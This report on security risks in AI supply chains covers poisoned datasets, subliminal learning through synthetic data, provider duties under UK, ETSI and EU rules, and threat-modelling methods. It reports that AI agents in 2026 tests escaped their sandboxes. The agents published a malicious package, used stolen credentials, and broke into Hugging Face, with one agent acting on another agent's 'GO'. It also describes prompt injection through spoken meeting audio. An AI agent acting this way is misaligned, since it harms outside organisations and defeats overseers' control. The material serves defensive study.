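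Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, which does not contradict the April study. If 2% of relays insert code, a random sample of 20 relays would include none of those about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). They also used harmless, separate requests without planted credentials, which might not trigger a selective attack. A developer who needs a relay should have the agent's own software reject any tool call that the request did not permit.

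### Outputs that become training data

The 2023 table lists no provider for a system's output. When another developer trains a model on that output, the output becomes a dataset and the first system's operator becomes a data provider. Inspecting such a dataset may not reveal what it passes on to the new model.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called the effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on these numbers, which never mention cats, becomes more likely to name the cat when asked about its favourite animal.

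The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, θ₀. Suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher from θ₀ by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared difference, its own first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

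Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the two models start from different parameters, their derivatives differ and this guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary for transfer.

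Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose starting parameters and training data they could compare. They trained student models on number sequences from teacher models that had a favourite animal. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
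|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin makes transfer much stronger but is not required. Explanations of the effect still differ. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* connects it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) links it to directions in the model's internal activity. When adding a trait's direction to that activity did not produce the trait, as with raccoons and giraffes, students did not learn the trait from the numbers either.

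Filtering is a weak defence because the signal may not be in any particular word or number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one model family, but only 5% to 36% in another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that code and worked solutions to maths problems can carry traits too. The student often acquires related traits as well, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's trait, so testing only for that trait could miss the change.

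Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and the effect can occur without an attack. An operator may pass on a trait it has never noticed. A developer who buys or generates synthetic data should therefore record which model produced it and whether that model shares an origin with the one being trained.

### Provider, tool or attacker?

An AI system that labels data or writes a training program usually counts as a tool in the table. The company that runs it decides what to do with the result, so the company is the provider of the dataset or the learning mechanism. The model's provider belongs in the same row, as a labelling firm's subcontractor would. If the system reads outside text while it works, the people who wrote that text belong there too.

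In the summer of 2026, two AI companies reported incidents that are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, they did. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models entered the systems of three real organisations.

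In one run, the model found instructions for installing a software package that did not exist. It created an account on PyPI and published a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The model became a software provider by claiming an unused name, as the person behind torchtriton had done in 2022.

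The other case began in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, which made them data providers to anyone who downloaded it.

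There are good reasons to regard these agents as tools. Anthropic found no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own. The models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, mostly in the false belief that everything around them was simulated. Both companies had chosen to run the tests without their usual safeguards. In a later test at OpenAI, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public product's instructions and software. The operator's choices therefore strongly affected the outcome. Regulators also look to the operator. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of the two companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

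The case for treating an agent as an actor is that no person chose the victims. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". One of its agents stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part. At Anthropic, one model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, while an older one continued. Agents with the same operator and similar tasks behaved differently, and the operator's intentions cannot explain the difference. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* emphasises how far the agent went beyond what the researchers intended.

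A map of providers should make the operator responsible for whatever the agent supplies, because a company can sign a contract, repair a fault and pay compensation. The agent still needs its own entry among the possible attackers. If a security team at Hugging Face had asked what OpenAI could gain from attacking Hugging Face, it would have found no motive and might have crossed OpenAI off the list. OpenAI also needed to list the agents as possible attackers, because they took control of one of its own research clusters, as a dishonest employee might.

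The entry should record what the agent can actually reach. Anthropic believed its test machines had no internet access, and OpenAI believed its agents could not communicate, so a list based on either belief would have left out the attacker.

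## Laws, codes and inventories that give providers duties

The 2023 table shows who could tamper with each asset but doesn't assign anyone a duty to prevent tampering. Governments and standards bodies have since written such duties, most of which are voluntary.

Suppose the delivery company wants a language model to sort job applications from drivers. It buys old applications, labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable", from a data vendor. It starts from a free model that somebody uploaded to a model hub, and also trains it on posts from an abandoned, unmoderated web forum about delivery work where strangers can still post. If an attacker has poisoned any of these, the finished system could move every application containing a certain phrase to the top of the list. The rules differ on whether the vendor, the model's author or the company has to act.

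### How responsibility gets lost between firms

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argued that no single party produces such a system's behaviour. Several parties each control a part, and the result depends on how the parts work together, so each party can truthfully say that it did not cause the harm alone. They also described an *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which a company can no longer see who is involved. The delivery company knows its vendor but may never have heard of the firm that the vendor paid to label the applications, and that firm may not know that its labels now affect who gets an interview.

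The survey by Plexal and GCSCC gives a rough idea of how close this horizon is. The 78% who reported limited or partial visibility were 14 of the 18 respondents, who came from 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and Lloyds Banking Group. They were not a random sample, since some organisations supplied more than one respondent and GCSCC itself is on the list. Even with a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 91%. The survey is decent evidence that poor visibility occurs even in large organisations that take security seriously, but it cannot show how common the problem is.

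Plexal and GCSCC also list 11 "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear. The list includes bought data and pre-trained models but has no separate entry for public web data.

Besides lacking visibility, engineers may not see a problem as theirs to address. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many thought that answering the questions in responsible AI guidelines was not their job or not within their power. They worked on one module of a larger product and often expected the person before or after them to deal with possible harms. Widder and Nafus studied harm in general rather than attacks, but the same habit could affect checks for poisoning. The vendor may leave testing the applications to a buyer who assumes it has already been done.

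### The UK's five groups

A code that names the responsible party can prevent misunderstandings about who must act. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles and states which groups each one mainly concerns. The Code is voluntary, but an organisation that wants to comply must meet the provisions that use "shall". Provisions that use "should" are recommendations.

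| Group in the UK Code | Who belongs to it | Closest stakeholders in the 2023 table |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anyone who creates or adapts a model or system | System developer, model provider, an outside party that does the training |
| System Operators | Organisations that deploy a model or system | System operator |
| Data Custodians | Anyone who controls permissions for the data or their integrity | Data provider, manager of data sources |
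| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | End-user |
| Affected entities | People and technologies that the system does not affect directly | None |

The matches in the last column are approximate. Nearly all the duties fall on the first three groups.

Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including the connections between them. This is close to the first step of the AIST method, but the inventory does not have to state who provided each asset. The delivery company could comply by listing "labelled applications" without naming the vendor. However, the Code also requires due diligence on outside providers and recommends that developers document the sources of their training data. A company that follows all of these provisions will probably have the information for a table of providers, though it may be spread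 across three files.

The vendor's position is less clear. It controls the integrity of the applications until delivery, which fits the definition of a Data Custodian, but the UK government says organisations that sell models and components are probably out of scope if they "do not play a role in developing or deploying them". The government refers such sellers to its codes on software and company governance.

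The remark does not mention datasets. A vendor that collected and labelled the applications has developed what it sells, so the remark probably does not exclude it. A broker that bought and resold the finished dataset might fall outside the Code, even though the broker could have altered every label. The same reading would probably exclude a model hub that only hosts other people's files.

The public model's author is a Developer, because that group includes individuals and covers open-source models. An author who follows the Code has to publish hashes of the model's components, document any public training data and test the model's security before release. An anonymous uploader has little reason to do any of this. The Code is also not designed for academics whose systems nobody will deploy. That exception fits public models poorly, because a research group may upload a model it doesn't plan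 to deploy, and a delivery company may then build a product on it.

If a model's author does nothing, the duty passes to whoever uses the model. A System Operator that chooses a poorly documented model must assess the risk, add controls and be able to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed. Developers and System Operators must also repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use.

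For the forum, the Code gives the duty to the developer who copies the posts, rather than to a manager. Developers must document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The UK government explains that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

A more specific provision recommends, but does not require, recording the web address of each page and the date and time of collection. Suppose a researcher finds that a stranger began posting poisoned text on a forum on 3 March. A company that recorded addresses and dates can check whether it copied the forum before or after that day. A company that recorded only "public web text, spring" has to either discard everything from that period or risk keeping the poisoned text. Neither record would help if nobody noticed the attack.

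### From British code to European standard

The UK government wrote the Code partly as a draft for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

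The provisions on inventories, hashes and public data are the same as in the Code. Recording the address and date of a web page is still only a recommendation. Companies can follow the standard voluntarily, and a buyer can make it binding on the data vendor by writing it into a contract.

ETSI left the remark about vendors out of its chapter on stakeholders. Its announcement describes the standard as useful to everyone in the supply chain "from vendors to integrators and operators" (ETSI, 2026). The change is limited, because ETSI kept the same five groups and did not add one for sellers. The standard no longer explicitly excuses brokers, but a broker has duties only if it fits the definition of a Data Custodian.

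ETSI also linked two of the groups to roles in the EU's AI Act. Developers can be "providers", and System Operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. The standard links Data Custodians to no such role, which is a first sign that EU law focuses less on data vendors.

The Code is due to change again, as the UK government promised to update it to match the ETSI standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) predicted in January that the update would come soon. If the government copies ETSI's chapter on stakeholders, the remark about vendors will disappear from the Code too.

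### Ten questions for a buyer

The supply-chain guidance that Australia issued with New Zealand's NCSC and six other partner agencies starts from the buyer's side. It divides an AI system into five groups of components:

- data
- models
- software
- infrastructure and hardware
- third-party services

The list improves on the 2023 table by including hardware and by making clear that a service can be a risk even if it never delivers a file. It has no separate entry for a data source, though, so a buyer who works through it starts with data that somebody has already collected. "Third-party services" also overlaps with the other groups, since a third party may supply the data, the model or the machines.

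The guidance contains ten key questions. For data poisoning, the buyer should ask how the supplier ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with the training data. Other questions concern malware hidden in a model, vulnerable software libraries and a third party's poor security habits. Only one, listed under low-quality or biased data rather than under attacks, is directly about where something comes from, so a buyer could get good answers to the other nine without learning who made the model.

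The guidance creates no legal duties, so it binds suppliers only through contracts. The agencies recommend contracts that set security requirements, give the buyer a right to audit and state which party is responsible for what. They warn that work with third parties can leave shared responsibilities ambiguous, the problem Widder and Nafus found among engineers. They also want suppliers to report security incidents when they discover them. The delivery company could require all of this in its contract with its data vendor.

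The company has no contract with the author of the public model. For such models, the agencies advise buyers to prefer reputable publishers who disclose their training data and known limitations, and to keep a register of model versions that the buyer has tested and approved. They also advise buyers to treat everything from the web as untrusted, which is sensible for the forum but leaves all the work to the company.

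The agencies recommend checksums, hashes and digital signatures for data and models. These methods show only that the data match what the source published, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication.

### Bills of materials and signed models

New Zealand's NCSC and its partners ask organisations to require and maintain an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of an AI system's components and their origins. Software companies already use such lists to check whether a product contains a library with a known fault. The agencies point readers to CycloneDX, a format for these lists that has a version for machine learning.

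An entry for the public model might contain the following, with invented names and without the format's punctuation.

| Field | Entry | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model | The file itself |
| Name and version | route-text 2.1 | The publisher's page |
| Supplier | Account "fernlab" on a model hub | That the account exists, but not who is behind it |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 7c1e…90ab | The hash of the downloaded file |
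| Licence | Apache 2.0 | The licence text |
| Training data | Public web text, collected March 2026 | Nothing, unless the publisher releases the data |
| Known limitations | English only | The model's answers in other languages |

The hash is the easiest field to verify. The training data matter most for poisoning, but the company has to trust the author's description of them. Even an honest author can be wrong, because they may not know who wrote the web text.

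A *signed model* records less, because the signature does not list what went into the model, but it protects what it does record better. The publisher signs a hash of the model's files, and the company checks the signature against the hash of its own download. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files, and nobody has changed them since.

Signatures and bills of materials work best together. If there is no signature, an attacker who replaces the model on a server may also be able to replace the bill of materials next to it. A company that has only a valid signature may not know which dataset the publisher used.

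Neither a signature nor an inventory listing can show that a dataset's contents are clean. If a vendor changes 50 labels from "unsuitable" to "suitable" before it signs and lists the dataset, every check will still pass.

New Zealand's NCSC and its partners have higher hopes for two other methods. One is *lineage tracking*, which would record every change to a dataset since its creation. The record could expose the 50 altered labels, provided the vendor does not control it. Lineage tracking would miss a forum post that was poisoned when it was written, because there would be no later change to record.

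In a *reproducible build*, the publisher releases the components and instructions so that the user can build the model again and compare checksums. The comparison could reveal that the trainer added a backdoor during training, but it would miss poisoned data, which would produce the same poisoned model both times. Random choices and rounding can also give two honest training runs different checksums, and few buyers could afford to train a large language model again.

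The records are more useful after an attack. When a researcher reports that version 2.1 has a backdoor, the company can search its bills of materials for that version and find every system that contains it. A signature also makes it hard for a publisher to deny having released the file. That may discourage a known vendor, but it will not discourage someone who opened an account last week under an invented name.

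### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act uses the word "provider" differently from the AIST table. Under the Act, a provider is a party that develops an AI system or a *general-purpose model*, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks; a large language model is an example. A party that puts a system into service under its own name is also a provider. The delivery company is therefore the provider of the job-application system, even though other parties supplied most of the assets.

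CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft standard that repeats the Act's definitions, lists providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors as "operators". Data vendors are not included, and even distributors, the closest match, supply finished AI systems rather than data.

The Act reaches some suppliers indirectly, through the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that sorts job applications. Article 25 requires this provider and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for the system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Article does not mention datasets. A labelling service would probably count as a service, but a vendor of ready-made datasets could argue that it supplies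 none of the four. Even if the Article applies, the Act requires the vendor to give information and help but does not require it to guarantee clean data.

Article 25 exempts third parties that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. For instance, the author of a small free model that recognises handwriting would have no duty to make such an agreement.

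If the free model is general-purpose, its author can be a provider without charging money, as long as the release is part of a commercial activity. The author must then have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of general-purpose models must normally also document how they trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build on it. The Act exempts open models from these last two duties unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The exemption spares small publishers work, but it removes the documents from which the delivery company could learn most about how its model was trained.

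Many free models fall outside these rules altogether. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ arithmetic operations in training as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. A common estimate of the operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents had 13 billion parameters and about 260 billion tokens:

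6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 260 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10²².

That is about a fifth of the threshold, so the publisher of a similar model would probably have no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

The training summary also reveals little about a source like the forum. In the Commission's template, large providers list the top 10% of the web domains they copied, ranked by the amount of content, and small ones list fewer. An abandoned forum or a cheap expired domain that an attacker might buy would rarely appear on the list. The template does not require a date for each page either.

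These duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though providers have two extra years to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that amendments in July also gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, a larger role in enforcement.

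The same amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including the rules on poisoning. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, only days before many of those duties would have begun. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as the one that sorts job applications. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. For the delivery vehicles, the Act leaves most requirements to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

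As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require the company to protect its job-application system against poisoned data. From December 2027, the company will have to take appropriate measures against the poisoning of data and pre-trained components, whoever caused it, and examine where its data came from. These duties will apply even though the vendor sold it the applications and nobody managed the forum.

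Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin. The draft standard for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, from CEN-CENELEC, the joint name of two European standards bodies. It went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

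The draft's order of work resembles the AIST method. The provider identifies the assets that matter for security, then the vulnerabilities and threats, and then the risks. A binding annex lists assets specific to AI. For data poisoning and model poisoning, the provider must consider measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. The draft also requires tests of how well the system resists poisoning. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation.

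The draft's stated aim is resilience against "unauthorized third parties", which could exclude a data vendor, since the vendor has permission to supply the data. Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity had the same weakness. But the draft's definition of data poisoning covers any attacker who manipulates training data, so a careful provider would count the vendor as a possible attacker.

### Control and answerability

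Having nobody in control of an asset is a different problem from having nobody answerable for it. A party controls an asset if it can change or protect it. A party is answerable for an asset if it has a duty to explain what happened to it or to put the damage right. The job-application system has an example of every combination of control and answerability, assuming that the company follows the UK Code and that the public model is too small to count as general-purpose.

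| Asset | Who controls it? | Who is answerable for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications bought under a good contract | The vendor, until delivery | The vendor, to the company |
| Free public model | Its author, until the company downloads it | Nobody further up the chain |
| Forum posts that the company copied | Nobody, while they are on the forum | The company, which has to document them |
| Forum posts that the model's author used in training | Nobody, while they were on the forum | Nobody further up the chain |

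The third row shows that some duties can still apply to a source that nobody manages. Nobody can stop a stranger from posting on the forum, but the company chose to copy the posts and can keep a record of them. In the second row, by contrast, the author could have protected the model completely but owes the company nothing.

A team that fills in the AIST table could therefore add a column for the answerable party. Where the team enters "nobody" as the provider, it would look for technical protection, such as filtering the posts before training. If nobody is answerable, the team would either find a supplier who will sign a contract or accept the duty itself.

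The forum posts in the last row are the hardest to deal with, because the company may not know they exist. Even so, from December 2027 it will have to answer to regulators for the whole system, including whatever the model learned from those posts. It can test the model and train it further, but it cannot make an anonymous author disclose the training data. If it needs that information, it may have to choose another model.

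## How the method compares with other ways of finding threats

Other methods begin with a catalogue of known attacks or a diagram of the system. Dandy's *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* organises the work around four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good job? The provider table helps mainly with the first two. A team can use it to record where a system's parts come from and who could tamper with them, but needs other sources to learn how the tampering works.

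### One poisoned dataset, five methods

Suppose the vendor of the job applications changes 50 labels before supplying them, so that the finished model favours any application containing a certain phrase. The delivery company could look for this threat with the provider table or with one of four alternatives. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the American research organisation MITRE, are catalogues of attacks. STRIDE and MAESTRO, a newer framework for systems of AI agents, are procedures for examining a particular system.

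| Method | What the team starts from | What the team gets | Where the vendor's dataset belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider table | Assets and who provides each | Possible attackers for each asset | Dataset row, with the vendor as a possible attacker |
| NIST taxonomy | The attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge | A class of attack and its defences | Poisoning through control of training data |
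| ATLAS | Stages of an attack | Documented techniques, cases and defences | Compromise of the supply chain |
| STRIDE | A diagram of data flows | Threats of six types at each trust boundary | Tampering, where the data enter |
| MAESTRO | A description of the system in seven layers | Threats within and across layers | Foundation models or data operations |

An analyst using the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues would choose wrong answers as the attacker's goal and "training data control" as the capability. Because a phrase triggers the behaviour, these choices lead to the entry on backdoor poisoning and the known defences against it. That entry is the same whether the vendor, an intruder or one of the company's engineers changed the labels. The definition of training data control also assumes that the attacker controls only a subset of the data, whereas a vendor may control all of it.

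ATLAS is closer to a record of past incidents and research. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020, and every technique in it is based on published research or a documented incident. EC-Council, a security training company, counts 16 tactics (the attacker's aims at different stages), 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 defences. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes a label for the strength of the evidence. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting.

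The vendor's dataset would probably fall under supply-chain compromise. MISP, a threat-sharing project that copies the ATLAS data, describes this technique as gaining initial access by compromising the parts of the supply chain unique to machine learning. That description fits an outsider who breaks into the vendor better than a vendor that poisons its own product, because the company willingly accepts the vendor's data. But ATLAS has a practical advantage over the provider table, because MITRE (2026) has developed scripts for rehearsing attacks, including prompt injection against company chatbots.

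Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. A team using STRIDE draws the data flows, marks the *trust boundaries* (where data pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees) and checks each crossing for STRIDE's six types of threat. The vendor's delivery crosses such a boundary, so the team would consider tampering. It might then list a digital signature as the control and move on, although the vendor can sign a poisoned file. A team that draws only the running system may miss the delivery.

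MAESTRO comes from Ken Huang of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. *AIを利用したシステムに対する脅威モデリング手法の評価とAIセキュリティWGの活動について* (Hattori [服部], 2026) lists its seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent framework, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem of other agents, tools and people. Poisoned training data is an example threat in the foundation-model layer. A team would then consider how the poisoned data could affect other layers, for instance by making an agent misuse a tool. The job-application system has no agents, so several layers would be nearly empty.

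Only the provider table directly identifies the vendor. The company could use it to find out whose data to worry about, then look up the attack in ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy to learn how it works and what might stop it.

### The Japanese exercise

The Japan Network Security Association (JNSA) compared STRIDE, MAESTRO and an extension that its working group calls STRIDE+AI. The extension adds threats such as poisoned training data, model extraction and adversarial examples. The group prepared three example systems:

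- a factory inspection system with its own image-recognition model
- a web application that sends recordings of meetings to outside services for transcription and summary
- a travel agency's assistant, in which several agents plan trips, make bookings and take payments

Hattori, who leads the group, presented the results for the meeting application in July 2026. The group found six weaknesses with STRIDE, nine weaknesses with STRIDE+AI, and six threats with MAESTRO. The table gives the risk score of each finding and groups related prompt-injection findings in one row.

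| Finding | STRIDE | STRIDE+AI | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could guess the invitation code | 9 | 9 | Not found |
| Customers log in with only a password | 5.3 | 5.3 | Not found |
| No limit on requests | 5.3 | 5.3 | 9 |
| No check on the summaries that come back | 4 | 4 | Not found |
| No audit log | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| No check for confidential information in recordings | 1.7 | 1.7 | Not found |
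| Prompt injection and related effects | Not found | 4, 6 and 6 | 3, in four entries |

The invitation code lets a customer share a summary. Anyone who guesses a code could read what was said in a private meeting, which makes this the most serious weakness in both STRIDE lists. The MAESTRO list omits it. The code has little to do with the AI, and a team working through the layers of an AI system can easily overlook an ordinary web page.

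MAESTRO was more useful for finding the routes an attack could take. In one scenario, an attacker speaks instructions during the meeting, the transcription service turns them into text, and the language model follows them when it writes the summary. In another, an attacker exploits a weakness in the servers to alter the recording. With STRIDE+AI, the group listed possible effects, such as biased summaries, a leaked system prompt and requests to outside websites, but not these two routes.

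The scores come from different formulas. For STRIDE, they equal the average of exploitability, prevalence and detectability, multiplied by technical impact. The password-only login therefore gets

(2 + 3 + 3)/3 × 2 ≈ 5.3.

For MAESTRO, the group multiplied likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3. The missing request limit scores 9 this way but 5.3 on the other method's scale, which also ends at 9, so a team that switched methods might fix problems in a different order.

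The totals are also a poor measure of quality. A "weakness" in one list may correspond to several "threats" in another. In the STRIDE+AI round, the group noted that input and output checks already existed, but kept the two first-round findings that such checks were missing. Removing them would reduce the total from nine weaknesses to seven. Hattori compares the lists with one another, not with a verified list of the application's flaws, so the exercise cannot show how many dangers all three methods missed.

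Hattori concludes that MAESTRO helped the group assess threats to the AI in detail but helped little with the system around it, and recommends examining both at the same time. An overview, two kinds of diagram and a description of the data were enough for STRIDE and STRIDE+AI, but more documentation of the AI's inner workings would have helped with MAESTRO. Hattori also recommends including people from different roles, such as attackers and defenders, and either having at least one participant with deep knowledge of AI security or giving the group a lesson on AI threats beforehand.

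The group did not test the provider table. A team using the table on the meeting application would probably list the transcription service, the language model's provider and everyone who speaks in a meeting. The team would probably miss the guessable code, as the group did with MAESTRO, because Kawamoto and colleagues leave ordinary software faults to other standards.

A second evaluation, the 2026 conference poster *Beyond STRIDE*, compared STRIDE with the EU AI Act. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE to derive 27 requirements for AI services, which covered 24% of the technical obligations they identified in the Act. Their own combination of eight methods produced 103 requirements and covered 98 of 100 obligations. They left out MAESTRO because it lacked enough peer-reviewed case studies. The 24% is weak evidence of how well STRIDE finds attacks, since the missing obligations include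 transparency and human oversight, which it was never meant to cover. Using a hazard analysis called STPA, they also found cases in which agents cause harm through fully authorised actions. This finding is relevant to data vendors, who also act within their permissions.

### What attackers can reach in practice

All these methods depend on assumptions about what an attacker can reach. Grosse and colleagues used their 2023 survey to compare the assumptions in research papers with conditions in industry. They concluded that all six attacks they studied were possible in practice, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had more access than is realistic.

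Grosse and colleagues drew on a review in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. They used the share of data from public sources to measure what an outsider could alter. Fewer than 10.7% of participants got 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. Another 20.4% got less than 10% from them, and 30.3% used no public data.

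Attacks that need queries showed a similar mismatch. The black-box evasion attacks in eight papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants had a limit in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15.5% allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.7% gave third parties access to the training data and the system's inputs, both of which an attacker needs for a backdoor planted through data.

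These figures describe outsiders better than providers. A company can truthfully answer that no third party has access to its training data even if a third party made the data and handed them over. A question about current access can miss this case, so the provider table is useful here.

An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that some of its 139 participants had encountered poisoning or evasion in practice. Both surveys predate the spread of agents, and Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The 2026 Plexal and GCSCC survey covers how far organisations can see down their supply chains, but not what an attacker can reach.

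### The case for starting from assets

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to "start with assets, not attacks". Microsoft argues that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as users' trust or the correctness of answers, although failures there do the most lasting damage. Naming the assets also makes a team decide what the system must never do. For example, the delivery company might decide that the model may never reject an applicant without a person reviewing the application.

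This supports the AIST method only in part, because the two lists of assets serve different purposes. Microsoft's list consists largely of things that people could lose, including their safety and privacy, while the AIST list consists mostly of things that go into the system or come out of it. User trust, for example, doesn't belong in a provider table because nobody supplies it. Microsoft's practical advice does overlap with the AIST method, since it includes mapping where untrusted data enter and asking which outside sources the system uses and on what assumptions about trust.

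A team that starts from known attacks, using ATLAS, has the advantage of spending its time on techniques that somebody has at least demonstrated. However, an asset list can help a team find an attack that has no public record, such as a vendor poisoning a paying customer's dataset.

### Cost, upkeep, ranking and motive

Long catalogues can take more effort than they save. Dandy, of the consultancy Shostack + Associates, reports three recurring complaints from client work: the catalogues require a lot of training, they repeat findings from standard security engineering, and many of their findings are academic or impossible to act on. Dandy proposes PHANTOM-B, a deliberately narrow method that fits on a wallet card and leaves out anything that ordinary threat modelling should already catch. The article gives no measurements and promotes the firm's book, but the complaints are plausible. Engineers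 have little reason to keep using a catalogue that leads them to problems they already know about, such as weak passwords.

The complaint applies more to the long list of controls behind the provider table than to the table itself, which is short. The table may still duplicate the purchasing department's list of suppliers, but that list will not include free models or forums that nobody manages, which are the entries a team is most likely to forget.

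A provider table also becomes outdated when a supplier changes, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. Attack catalogues become outdated as attackers develop new techniques, which a team relying on one has to follow. MITRE ATLAS listed 112 entries in September 2025 (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques), while EC-Council counts 170 in 2026, probably also including sub-techniques. A team relying on the provider table has to keep track of its own purchases and downloads. It could check the provider each time it buys or downloads something, for example by refusing to install a new package until somebody has entered its publisher in the table.

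A more serious fault is that the method doesn't rank threats. Microsoft proposes using impact to decide which threats get attention and likelihood to decide the type of response. Multiplying the two can make a risk look too small in large systems, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Under this rule, the delivery company from the camera example would rank a backdoor affecting every vehicle above an altered sign on one street. It would still need likelihood to choose among the providers who could plant a backdoor.

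*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) also estimates how often each threat will occur and how much it will cost. An analyst turns a general threat into a concrete scenario, then uses expert opinion and past incidents to set ranges for its frequency and impact. This should work reasonably well for stolen passwords, which have a long history of incidents. For a dishonest data vendor, the analyst would have almost no incidents to use, so the ranges would mostly reflect an expert's guess.

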